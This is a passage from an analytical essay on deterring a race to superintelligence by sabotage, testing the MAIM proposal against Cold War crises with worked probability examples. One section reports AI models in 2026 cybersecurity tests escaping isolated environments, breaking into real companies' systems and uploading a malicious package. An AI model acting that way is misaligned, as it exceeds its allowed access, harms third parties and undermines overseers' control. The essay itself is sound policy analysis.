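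The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 fit Tertrais's view well, because catching such errors was the duty officers' job. The events of October 1962 fit it less well. The officer at Volk Field who stopped nuclear-armed fighters by flashing his headlights was not following a procedure. Arkhipov happened to be aboard B-59 rather than one of the other three submarines, and in Ketov's version a signalling officer blocking a stairway also mattered. But Pliyev obeyed his orders, and Shumkov, on B-130, said he had never meant to fire.

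Luck at one step also does not prove that war was near, because other steps remained. If Savitsky had fired his torpedo, Kennedy would still have had to decide how to respond. In about two-thirds of cases, the estimates of Carnegie's participants implied that a nuclear conflict was more likely to stop after the first use than to lead to American use, and least likely to reach the American homeland. A reader who shares their optimism can accept that luck prevented a nuclear explosion in 1962 and still think the chance of all-out war was small.

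New evidence could change the argument, such as the Soviet General Staff's records of the night of Petrov's false alarm or the closed Russian naval files on B-59. Records of drills would be more useful, because they show what many people did with the same information. If 95 of 100 trained officers, shown what Petrov saw, called it a false alarm, his judgement was ordinary and the system deserves much of the credit. If only 40 did, the Soviet Union was lucky in who was on duty. The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because they come mostly from American files, with some from Soviet ones, and governments have more reason to hide episodes they handled badly.

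## The 2025 proposal to deter a race to superintelligence by sabotage

Writers on AI deterrence are roughly where Schelling and Wohlstetter were before 1962, with a theory and no crisis to check it against. Most are responding to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research group; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who at the time ran Scale AI, which prepares training data. Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper argued that states would sabotage a rival's project before letting the rival win sole control of such a system, and that a state expecting sabotage would not seek that control. It called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after MAD. It also proposed keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive in the technology.

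### Why a rival's lead would threaten survival

A state with thousands of AI scientists that outperformed any human might develop a second and third new weapon before its rivals could counter the first. Some of these weapons, such as very good missile defences, could undermine nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compared such a state's advantage to that of the Conquistadors over the Aztecs. Rivals would also have to fear that the state would lose control of its AI, which could endanger every country.

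The danger depends on how fast the lead grows. The proposal's main concern is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing better AI systems. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another when its research speeds up tenfold. By the time the follower reaches that point six months later, the leader is ahead by what would have taken five years at the old pace.

In April 2025, the AI policy analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that such a gap would open. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* pointed out that China had stayed about six months behind the United States since 2022, that it could probably steal a finished model, and that a nuclear power might protect its missiles well enough to keep a second strike. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that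 most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that no government can base its security on the hope that they are wrong.

A threat of sabotage depends on what governments believe about the gap between them and their rivals. Leaders who think they can live with a rival's lead have no reason to attack, even if they are mistaken.

### From spoiled training runs to missile strikes

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arranged the possible attacks as a ladder. A state would begin with espionage, to learn what its rival is building, and then move to covert sabotage. Hackers or recruited insiders could spoil a training run, the long computation that produces a model, so that the model disappoints and nobody knows why. Overt cyberattacks come next, for example on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Physical attacks on the data centres follow, though *Superintelligence Strategy* treats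 these as a last resort and probably unnecessary. At the top of the ladder, a state would threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

An escalation ladder gives the target a chance to stop at each rung. It also lets a saboteur who does not know which methods will work try the milder ones first.

The proposal includes several measures to keep the arrangement stable. Governments would explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a general war. They would say which projects they consider destabilising, leave ordinary uses of AI alone, and build large data centres far from cities. They would also accept inspections, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals could no longer sabotage them.

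### A forecast and a recommendation

The paper contains both a claim about how states will behave and advice about what they should do, and readers have found it hard to tell the two apart. The claim is that MAIM is the default, because states can already spy on and disrupt each other's AI projects and will want to if a rival comes close to dominance. A bid for dominance is therefore dangerous whether or not anybody signs an agreement. The opening pages describe this as the present situation, but the answers to likely questions at the end more cautiously call it a dynamic that "may soon exist". In those answers, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also deny that they are advocating attacks, and compare their work to analysing MAD, which did not mean advocating nuclear war.

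The proposal advises preserving this condition as technology changes. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of the proposal agreed that the paper could have been clearer and described its recommendation as working to keep AI projects mutually vulnerable.

The description is only partly established. It requires that states can sabotage AI projects, that they would want to, and that each expects the other to. Hendrycks and his co-authors give reasons for the ability and the motive, but deterrence depends on the expectation, and there is little sign of it. In early 2026, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, found no evidence that either government was thinking this way. He wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while most Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which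 spreading AI through the economy mattered as much as having the best model. If he is right, governments have the means to sabotage each other's AI projects, but the threat does not yet deter them.

### Where the comparison with MAD breaks

Both arrangements rest on mutual vulnerability, though they have little else in common. Each side holds back because an attempt to win would bring a response it cannot block, and each has to accept this exposure.

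| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
| Response | Retaliation after the attack | Sabotage before the bid succeeds |
| What the response costs the offender | Far more than it could gain | The gain itself |
| What stays exposed | Each side's cities | Each side's AI projects |
| What needs protecting | The forces that retaliate | The ability to sabotage in time |

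MAIM is a threat of preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger in the future. Hendrycks and Khoja call it pre-emption, but the rival need not be about to attack anyone. In Snyder's terms, the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder are deterrence by denial, while MAD is deterrence by punishment.

MAIM avoids one problem that Ellsberg saw in nuclear threats. A state gains nothing by carrying out a nuclear threat once deterrence has failed, but a state that sabotages a dangerous project gains something because the project stops.

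Relying on sabotage has another drawback, which matters more for stability. A government with a secure second strike can wait, but one that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival finishes building superintelligence, because a rival that finishes first may be able to prevent any attack. Mazarr therefore says that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", in which peace held because neither side could gain by striking first.

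Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these differences. They describe the parallel with MAD as a teaching device, and say that critics who judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation have misunderstood it. Wildeford and Delaney had listed seven features that make MAD work and found none of them secure in MAIM. Two of their objections do miss the point, because MAIM does not need forces that survive a first strike, and a state can learn that training runs can be sabotaged without knowing who sabotaged its own. Their remaining objections apply to any threat of sabotage, whether or not it is compared to MAD.

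### Unclear red lines

To deter a rival, a state has to make clear what the rival must not do. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that AI development offers a clear place to draw that line, because it proceeds in small steps and no single step looks worth a war. Strategists call advancing in this way salami slicing.

David Abecassis makes the fullest version of the objection in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence. The views in the essay are his own, not MIRI's. Hendrycks had given thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as an example of a red line. Abecassis answers that this is about as late as anyone could react, and that the recursion might be over before a rival noticed it. Drawing the line earlier is also hard, because a model trained to be the best at programming will probably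 be better at AI research too, even if nobody intended it, and developers can improve a model a good deal after training ends.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence doesn't require exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Courts likewise enforce laws that use vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja add that where communication fails, the first acts of sabotage will show the rival that it has crossed a line.

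The comparison with the power grid makes the proposal look stronger than it is. A national blackout would be obvious within minutes, even if nobody had agreed beforehand how large was too large. A recursion would happen inside a company's data centres and could look much like the previous month's work with fewer people involved. Vague red lines may still be good enough if the process takes a year and rivals talk throughout, but more precise wording will not help if it takes weeks, as Abecassis thinks possible.

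### Progress that is hard to see

Even a clear line is useless if the other side cannot tell when somebody crosses it. Developers often cannot predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and foreign intelligence services know even less. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (13 March 2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that this could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

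*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes inspection as the remedy and would use the threat of sabotage to secure it, since a state that refuses inspectors invites attack. Abecassis finds this circular. A threat to punish a hidden act is weak without inspectors, but states will admit inspectors only if the threat is already strong. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something it can see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but that is a kind of blackmail governments have reason to resist.

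Hendrycks and Khoja answer that bad information is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect states to start with espionage, which is easy while most AI companies have poor security, and later add AI-assisted inspections and checks on where chips are located.

The sequence is possible, and uncertainty would exist without MAIM, but a doctrine can still make that uncertainty more dangerous. A government that has promised to act on signs of a recursion is under more pressure to act on doubtful signs than one that has promised nothing. The order of events also matters, because poor security makes both spying and theft easier, and companies have strong commercial reasons to improve it before any inspectors arrive.

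### Hidden and dispersed computing

Wildeford and Delaney expect that a determined state could make sabotage harder by putting data centres underground, spreading training over many sites or moving it after an attack. According to Mazarr, he and his RAND colleagues had argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

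Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading AI projects need billions of dollars of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Protecting all of this would take time and money that a racing state would rather spend on research. The defender in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's essay added that a state could treat the digging as a provocation and threaten any project that tried to build a large underground data centre.

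This reply is convincing for the period it describes, but it rests on facts about AI that can change. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours MAIM over an all-out race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most tasks), acknowledges this. If the leading projects became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, the threat would depend on ballistic missiles alone, a situation the paper calls "dangerously unstable". Falling costs also make sabotage harder. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) models how the price of reproducing an AI capability falls once somebody has demonstrated it, so that more and more actors would find it worth acquiring. He is writing about keeping AI from untrustworthy actors in general, but a state that relies on sabotage would also have more projects to find.

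### Sabotage that only delays

Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference and can go back to the last good version. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the American and Chinese teams usually sabotage each other's projects covertly, and both continue, but more slowly. He has not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development, though he admits the sample is small.

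Rehman and colleagues also argued, in a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses its project whether it gives the project up or races and is sabotaged, so it may as well race.

Invented numbers show how much follows from this. Suppose a state values winning the race at +100, the project costs 5, and giving up leaves it where it is, at 0. If s is the chance that sabotage succeeds, racing is worth

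100 × (1 − s) − 5,

which is positive unless s is above 95%. Now suppose that the saboteur also inflicts harm worth 100 on a state it catches. Racing is then worth 95 − 200s, and stops being worthwhile when s passes 47.5%. Denial alone has to be nearly certain, while denial with punishment can deter at even odds. This is why Abecassis thinks that MAIM would be pushed towards the top of its ladder, where the risk of a wider war is greatest.

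In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja set a more modest goal for MAIM, which they say can be useful without preventing superintelligence altogether. They argue that threats against an intelligence recursion would steer a racing state towards safer methods. Protecting a project would use up resources, and a state that kept protecting it despite every warning would have revealed its intentions, after which others could "consider sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja want to gain some years for states to build a more verifiable arrangement.

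A delay of some years could be very valuable if states used it well. But slowing a racing state falls short of the original promise that no state would dare to race, and the sober next steps most needed explaining. In September 2025, MAIM's proponents also likened it to the continuing American effort against Iran's nuclear programme, which is a discouraging example. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make Iran bargain the programme away had not succeeded. China would be a much harder target than Iran, and it has nuclear weapons.

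### Threats that are hard to believe

A state that attacks a rival's data centre has to expect a response. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear reply to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. The attacker would also look like the aggressor, because training a large model is a normal commercial activity today.

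The size of this problem depends on how sure the attacker is. Suppose Chinese leaders value American domination at −500 and a war at −1,000. If they are certain that an American project will lead to domination and that sabotage will work, they should accept a risk of war of up to 50% to stop it. If they think there is only a 10% chance of domination, leaving the project alone is worth −50, and the highest risk they should accept falls to 5%. If sabotage also has only an even chance of working, it falls to about 2.5%. Doubts about what AI can do and whether sabotage works therefore weaken the threat, and in 2025 there was plenty of doubt about both.

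Hendrycks and Khoja expect the doubts about AI to shrink. Intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, and analysts in both countries understand the stakes. They argue that norms follow strategic facts, and that few people in 1930 would have believed in MAD. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and sabotage is self-defence. An escalation ladder also lets a state prove its resolve in small steps.

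Their answer works for the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, since covert cyberattacks are cheap, deniable and familiar, but these are also the attacks most likely to cause only a delay. Missile strikes might do more, but it is harder to believe that anyone would order them. A state that wanted to escape MAIM could make attacks less credible by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its data centres, and less effective by hardening and hiding them. Wildeford and Delaney describe this as an alternative for the United States that is risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed rules. The defender in the comments called it plausible, though destabilising.

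### Later versions and rivals

Most of the later proposals also address the risk of preventive war but offer different remedies. Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. Both are easier to monitor than a model's abilities, but the earlier line would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

Mazarr instead proposes what he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would invest enough to avoid falling far behind, watch the other closely, and hide, disperse and harden its computing so that no first strike could succeed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) give similar advice in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They would rather make the country able to withstand a rival's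 advances than restrict anyone's progress.

These proposals contradict MAIM on hardening, which Mazarr recommends and Hendrycks regards as a provocation. The disagreement depends on how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects it to come unevenly, through many small steps, so that at no single moment could anyone dominate. If he is right, states following MAIM would threaten war over a danger that will not arise. But if recursive AI improvement can produce a five-year lead in six months, dispersing and hiding projects would keep rivals from seeing it coming or stopping it.

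The leader could also make its lead less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to crush them. It concludes that this would be hard if rivals were already confident that the United States would do so, but more promising if they were unsure, because reassurance might then be enough to keep them from attacking.

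Modellers have begun to formalise the problem, and their results depend heavily on the game they choose. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Philip Root's June 2026 paper for RAND, starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, which differs from Chicken only in the order of the two worst outcomes. Ranked from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), a state gets 4 for sabotaging a rival that cooperates, 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both sabotage and 1 if it alone is sabotaged. Sabotage is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so both sides choose it and get 2, although both would prefer 3. In Root's version, cooperation gives the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is again the equilibrium.

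In this one-shot game, the sabotage happens, as in Abecassis's war games, although MAIM is supposed to make it unnecessary. Root's later models add repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" produced by AI breakthroughs. With the rankings above, repeated play can sustain cooperation if cheating ends it for good and each state values the next round at least half as much as the present one. A weapon that might end the rivalry makes later rounds worth less, so cheating becomes more tempting.

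*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race with a nuclear standoff. Suppose a first strike wins a prize V with probability π, brings disaster D if it fails, and costs I to attempt. It is worth trying only if V is greater than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π.

If D is 1,000 and I is 10, the prize must be worth more than about 122 when the strike has a 90% chance of success, but more than 9,100 when it has a 10% chance. A secure second strike raises this threshold by lowering π, and a more destructive war raises it by increasing D. In the race to AGI, D drops out of the calculation. A state that waits does not reduce the risk of catastrophe, because its rival may cause one anyway, so fear of catastrophe gives it no reason to wait. The paper concludes that deterrence fails. But sabotage is meant to make waiting safer by letting a cautious state stop a reckless one,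 so the result can also serve as an argument for having some means of doing so.

Others start from self-interest and reach the opposite conclusion. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. Roussel (2026) argues in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence.

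### What governments have said

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly adopted MAIM. Their one substantive joint commitment on AI and security predates the proposal. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* by Jake Sullivan (2026), who was Biden's national security adviser. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026. Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, said afterwards that the two countries would keep talking, but that it was "also our job to run the fastest", according to Mitchell (2026), in *Hegseth*.

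Chinese and American statements about sabotage suggest that both governments would resist it. In March 2026, when a reporter asked about American plans for AI-powered cyber tools, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of planting cyber capabilities in China's critical infrastructure and promised to protect the country "with all measures necessary". An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes a 2026 American memorandum requiring that no company or adversary be able to disable or degrade the AI systems the US government uses. The clause seems to come mainly from a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, and it does not cover every commercial training run, but it suggests that the United States is unlikely to agree to remain vulnerable to sabotage.

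American specialists are also asking for something close to the reverse of MAIM. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy "a significant gap" and proposes threatening sanctions and diplomatic penalties against anyone who steals American models or attacks American AI infrastructure. Under MAIM, a frightened rival would be expected to do these things.

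## The sabotage proposal tested against the crisis record

MAIM has never been tested in a crisis, so its critics and defenders have argued mostly from logic, as nuclear strategists did before 1962. The nuclear crises can supply some evidence, because threats of sabotage and retaliation depend on the same five assumptions. AI makes nearly all of them harder to satisfy. The main exception is time, since a government would probably have more than half an hour to check an alarm.

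| Assumption | Nuclear record | AI competition | Defenders' best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified choice | One man on each side had the final say in 1962, often with poor information | Harder: companies decide what to build | Governments can restrain companies, and companies have data centres to lose |
| Known stakes and forces | Leaders got most details wrong but knew that war would ruin them | Harder: progress is hard to see, and nobody agrees what a lead is worth | Spying is easy today, and talks and inspections can add to it |
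| Control of forces | Nobody fired a nuclear weapon without orders, but a Soviet crew shot down a plane | Harder: AI agents entered real systems in 2026 without orders | These were tests, and human hackers could carry out any sabotage |
| Reliable warning | Machines gave false alarms, which officers caught within minutes | Harder to judge, but with more time to check | A state can wait for a second source and try mild measures first |
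| Signals read as sent | Khrushchev understood the blockade, but both sides misread much else | Harder if the sabotage is covert | States can explain their threats in advance or privately admit an attack |

### Companies as well as governments

The assumption that each state chooses as one actor held up better in 1962 than Allison had expected. Kennedy and Khrushchev made the main decisions themselves, though officials had narrowed Kennedy's options and nobody corrected Khrushchev's belief that palm trees would hide the missiles. In AI, the people most likely to cross a rival's red line work for companies. Their managers choose what to train and how much research to hand over to AI systems, and they don't have to ask the government of the country that would be sabotaged.

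A threat against Washington therefore restrains American companies only if Washington is willing to restrain them, and Trump has suggested that he is not. On 19 November 2026 he said he opposed "strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI" (short for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI in general), according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A Chinese leader could reasonably conclude that a private threat to Trump would not stop an American laboratory.

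Defenders of MAIM can reasonably reply that governments evidently do give orders to AI companies when they care enough about the result. Three days before Trump spoke, his administration had tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. The new rules also covered overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. A company also risks losing data centres that cost billions of dollars to sabotage, so it may hold back even if its government does nothing.

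Sabotage that stops one company helps its competitors in the same country, and each of them may keep working in the hope that a competitor elsewhere is sabotaged. Companies also cannot sign treaties or admit foreign inspectors on a nation's behalf. The closest parallel in the Cuban crisis was Castro, whose interests differed from those of the government protecting him. He was willing to see the missiles used if the Americans invaded, but Moscow controlled them. AI companies, by contrast, own and run the systems that a rival state would fear.

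### Guessing at a rival's progress

In 1962 American analysts could count Soviet launchers in Cuba from photographs, though they missed 98 tactical warheads. An aerial photograph of a data centre shows its size and cooling equipment, but not what the computers inside are doing. Kennedy and Khrushchev both knew that a nuclear war would ruin them, which was all that Brodie's argument required. Governments have no such shared knowledge about AI. Mazarr found that most Chinese experts expected a gradual competition, while MAIM assumes that a short lead could become permanent. A government that does not realise its lead frightens others has little reason to slow down.

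*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible futures for AI policy, points out that the proposal works only under narrow conditions. Security at the leading projects has to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival governments to see each other's progress and interfere with it. Nobody sets that level deliberately, because each company chooses its own security. The survey also warns that governments are slow and may not develop the means of sabotage in time. A leader would then be unsure of his own capabilities as well as his rival's.

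Better surveillance would not necessarily strengthen deterrence by sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that AI will improve monitoring so much that covert sabotage may become infeasible. A state that can watch its own data centres closely enough to reassure foreign inspectors can probably also catch foreign saboteurs. Rivals would know more about each other's data centres but be less able to sabotage them.

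Defenders can answer that spying is easy for now and that talks can add to what spies find. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who say that talks on AI safety give Washington useful insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing almost certainly knows that talks can reveal such things. If rivals plan to sabotage each other, an honest account of a weakness helps the other side choose a target, so a threat of sabotage could make the talks less informative. Uncertainty does help the proposal in one way, because a racing state cannot be sure how far it can go before another state acts. Schelling's curved slope relied on the same kind of uncertainty, but the leaders it deterred agreed about what disaster they were risking.

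### Intrusions that nobody ordered

Soviet and American forces mostly obeyed their leaders in 1962, and the exceptions were dangerous because the other side could not tell who had given the order. After a Soviet crew shot down Anderson's U-2, Khrushchev himself wrongly blamed Castro. Events in 2026 suggest that the same confusion could arise more often with AI agents, systems that carry out long series of actions on a computer with little supervision.

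In July OpenAI was testing whether its models could turn known software bugs into working attacks. The test had about 900 problems, and OpenAI had removed the models' safeguards for it, according to Tom's Hardware. The models broke out of their isolated environment and searched for the answers on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible but did not know which model it used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record, and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own models on 21 July, ten days after the weekend of the attack, whereas in October 1962 only six days passed between Kennedy's speech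 and Khrushchev's agreement to withdraw the missiles.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during similar tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case. The testers had told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google have confirmed cases of their own, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also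 hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

In these 2026 accidents, models attacked real systems that they treated as part of a simulation. Nearly the reverse happened at NORAD in November 1979, when simulated data reached the real warning system and officers briefly saw an attack that did not exist.

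The fourth Anthropic case is the most worrying for a doctrine of sabotage. It happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed it. If a foreign government had asked in the spring whether an Anthropic model was behind the intrusion, the company could have honestly denied it and been wrong. Sagan found the same weakness in American nuclear forces, whose senior officials often did not hear about dangerous incidents.

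The source of an intrusion matters greatly to a state under MAIM. Suppose a Chinese laboratory finds an American AI agent inside its network during a tense week. The agent might belong to an intelligence service that is spying, an intelligence service preparing sabotage, or a company whose test has gone wrong. The laboratory's engineers would see much the same activity in each case, and a denial from the US government would be weak evidence, since it might not know the source either.

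Defenders can fairly say that all the intrusions came from tests, that companies can repair a misconfigured test, and that OpenAI and Anthropic reported themselves. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as the four. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm, but he said so after OpenAI had admitted responsibility, and no government was accusing another. States could leave sabotage to human hackers, who are slower but easier to command. This would keep their own operations under control, but a company's stray agent could still look like a state operation.

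### Striking on an alarm

American officers could dismiss the alarms of 1979 and 1980 quickly because an attack on a quiet night was so unlikely and their sensors showed nothing. A government watching for a bid for superintelligence cannot treat the danger as one chance in 100,000, because its rival's companies are always trying to build better AI.

In an invented example, a state would lose 100 if its rival crossed the line unopposed. Sabotage always works, but the state would lose 30 by carrying it out. If p is the probability that the rival is crossing the line, the expected loss from doing nothing is 100p, so the state should choose sabotage when p is above 30%.

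Before any report arrives, the state puts p at 10%. Its intelligence service is right 80% of the time, whether or not the rival is crossing. If the service raises the alarm, the probability becomes

(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 31%.

In 100 such situations, the rival would be crossing the line in 10, and the service would detect 8 of them. It would also raise false alarms in 18 of the other 90. The state would strike on all 26 warnings, and 18 of those attacks, about 69%, would hit a rival that was doing nothing forbidden, even though nobody had panicked or miscalculated.

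The state also gains very little. It loses 780 from its 26 attacks and another 200 from the two crossings its service missed, for a total of 980, compared with 1,000 if it never attacked. The rival faces an 80% chance of sabotage if it crosses the line and a 20% chance if it does not. It still has a reason to hold back, but a cautious rival that is attacked anyway will question whether restraint is worthwhile.

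Small changes in the assumptions reverse the decision, as the table shows.

| Change to the example | Strike when p exceeds | Probability after an alarm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 31% | Strike, mistaken 69% of the time |
| Intelligence is right 79% of the time | 30% | 29% | Hold back |
| Intelligence is right 95% of the time | 30% | 68% | Strike, mistaken 32% of the time |
| The state first puts p at 5% | 30% | 17% | Hold back |
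| Sabotage works half the time | 60% | 31% | Hold back |
| A second, independent service agrees | 30% | 64% | Strike, mistaken 36% of the time |

No intelligence service can tell whether it is right 79% or 80% of the time about something it has never seen before. Kennedy and Khrushchev had the same difficulty estimating the odds of war, and states would still have it under MAIM.

Defenders of the proposal can find their best reply in the last row. Hendrycks and Khoja expect months or years to pass between a recursion and superintelligence, whereas a president warned of Soviet missiles had 30 minutes at most. A government with months can look for a second source, and if that source contradicts the alarm, the probability falls back to 10% and the government should wait. It can also ask the rival for an explanation, or begin with a mild measure that it can stop.

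Extra time helps only if the second source is independent of the first. The four American command posts in November 1979 were not independent of one another, and neither would be two agencies that read the same stolen messages or two allies that share their reports. An agency can also collect alarming signs simply because its headquarters asked for them, as the KGB's London officers did. A government that announces which activities it will punish is likewise asking its spies to find them.

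People can also tell that a nuclear alarm was false once the predicted time of impact passes, as with the Tampa report in 1962, but an alarm about AI has no time of impact. If the state attacks and the project fails, the state's leaders will probably conclude that they acted just in time, because nobody can examine what the project would have become. If they hold back and nothing happens, they may think the rival has hidden the project well. Either way, they would learn little about how good their intelligence is.

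Intrusions create false alarms in the other direction. MAIM's ladder begins with espionage, but a hacker who can read a laboratory's files often has much of the access needed to corrupt them. The victim therefore has to guess the hacker's purpose, as Soviet officers had to guess NATO's when they watched it practise for nuclear war in 1983. Perroots chose not to raise the American alert over Soviet precautions he did not fully understand. A laboratory in his position would probably disconnect its systems and call in its government, and a second government would then have an unexplained alarm to deal with.

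### Sabotage that looks like bad luck

A threat can deter only if the other side notices it. Schelling held that the risk in brinkmanship must be recognisable, and Khrushchev seems to have understood this in May 1962, when he told the Presidium to send missiles to Cuba secretly and then declare them. The early rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder also involve secrecy, but they don't include a later declaration.

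If saboteurs secretly spoil a training run, its developers have plenty of ordinary explanations for the disappointing model. If 20 of every 100 training runs disappoint for technical reasons and saboteurs spoil 2 more, the chance that any given bad run was sabotaged is only about 9%, so developers will sensibly start by checking the code and the data. The saboteur still gains something, because the project loses time and money. But the developer's government does not learn that it has crossed a line, so it has no reason to change its policy.

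The Soviet air alert of 1983 had the same drawback. Commanders kept many of the measures secret, so those measures could not have served as a warning to NATO.

Once governments have publicly discussed sabotage, the opposite mistake of blaming sabotage for an accident also becomes likely. Engineers who know that a foreign service may be interfering with their work will suspect it after every unexplained failure, and so will the officials who fund them. A government might then retaliate for damage that its own company had caused.

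Hendrycks and Khoja answer part of this objection by arguing that a state needs to learn only that its projects are vulnerable, not who attacked them. That works if the state knows it was attacked, which the saboteur could ensure by admitting the attack privately. Robert Kennedy's meeting with Dobrynin on 27 October 1962 is an encouraging precedent, because he privately delivered a warning and an offer together. But his remark about restless generals had become a threatened coup by the time it appeared in Khrushchev's memoir. An admission would also show the victim which weakness to repair and give its leaders a culprit to punish.

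Overt attacks on power supplies or cooling systems are much easier to interpret, but they are also harder for the victim to ignore because other people can see them. A state choosing its methods under MAIM therefore has to weigh sending a clear message against avoiding retaliation.

### Fear and the cost of a mistake

All five assumptions failed to some degree in 1962, and there was still no war. Khrushchev had misjudged the Americans, lost touch with his submarines and believed false reports, yet he withdrew the missiles because he expected the Americans to retaliate if he fired. This is the best evidence for the sabotage proposal. If fear can restrain badly informed leaders, MAIM may work without precise red lines or accurate intelligence, as long as leaders expect a reckless bid for superintelligence to end badly for them.

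A mistake would also do much less harm. The worst outcome Allison's 1969 article considered for the Cuban crisis was more than 200 million deaths. A mistaken cyberattack on a training run might kill nobody, and a missile strike on a data centre far from any city would kill far fewer people than a nuclear weapon. The attacker could apologise and pay for the damage. *Against racing to AGI* adds that sabotage slows both rivals, giving researchers more time to make AI safe, while a race speeds both up. On this view, a policy that wrongly damages some data centres could still be better than a race that risks a catastrophe.

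Fear in 1962 came from the size of the possible disaster, and states can use less destructive weapons more easily. In the worked example, the state attacks only if it thinks the probability that its rival is misbehaving is above 30%. If the state loses 5 by carrying out sabotage instead of 30, the threshold falls to 5%, and it should attack at its starting estimate of 10% without waiting for an alarm. It would hold off only after a report that the rival was behaving well, which lowers the estimate to just under 3%. If it loses only 2, it would attack even after that report, and 90% of its targets would be innocent.

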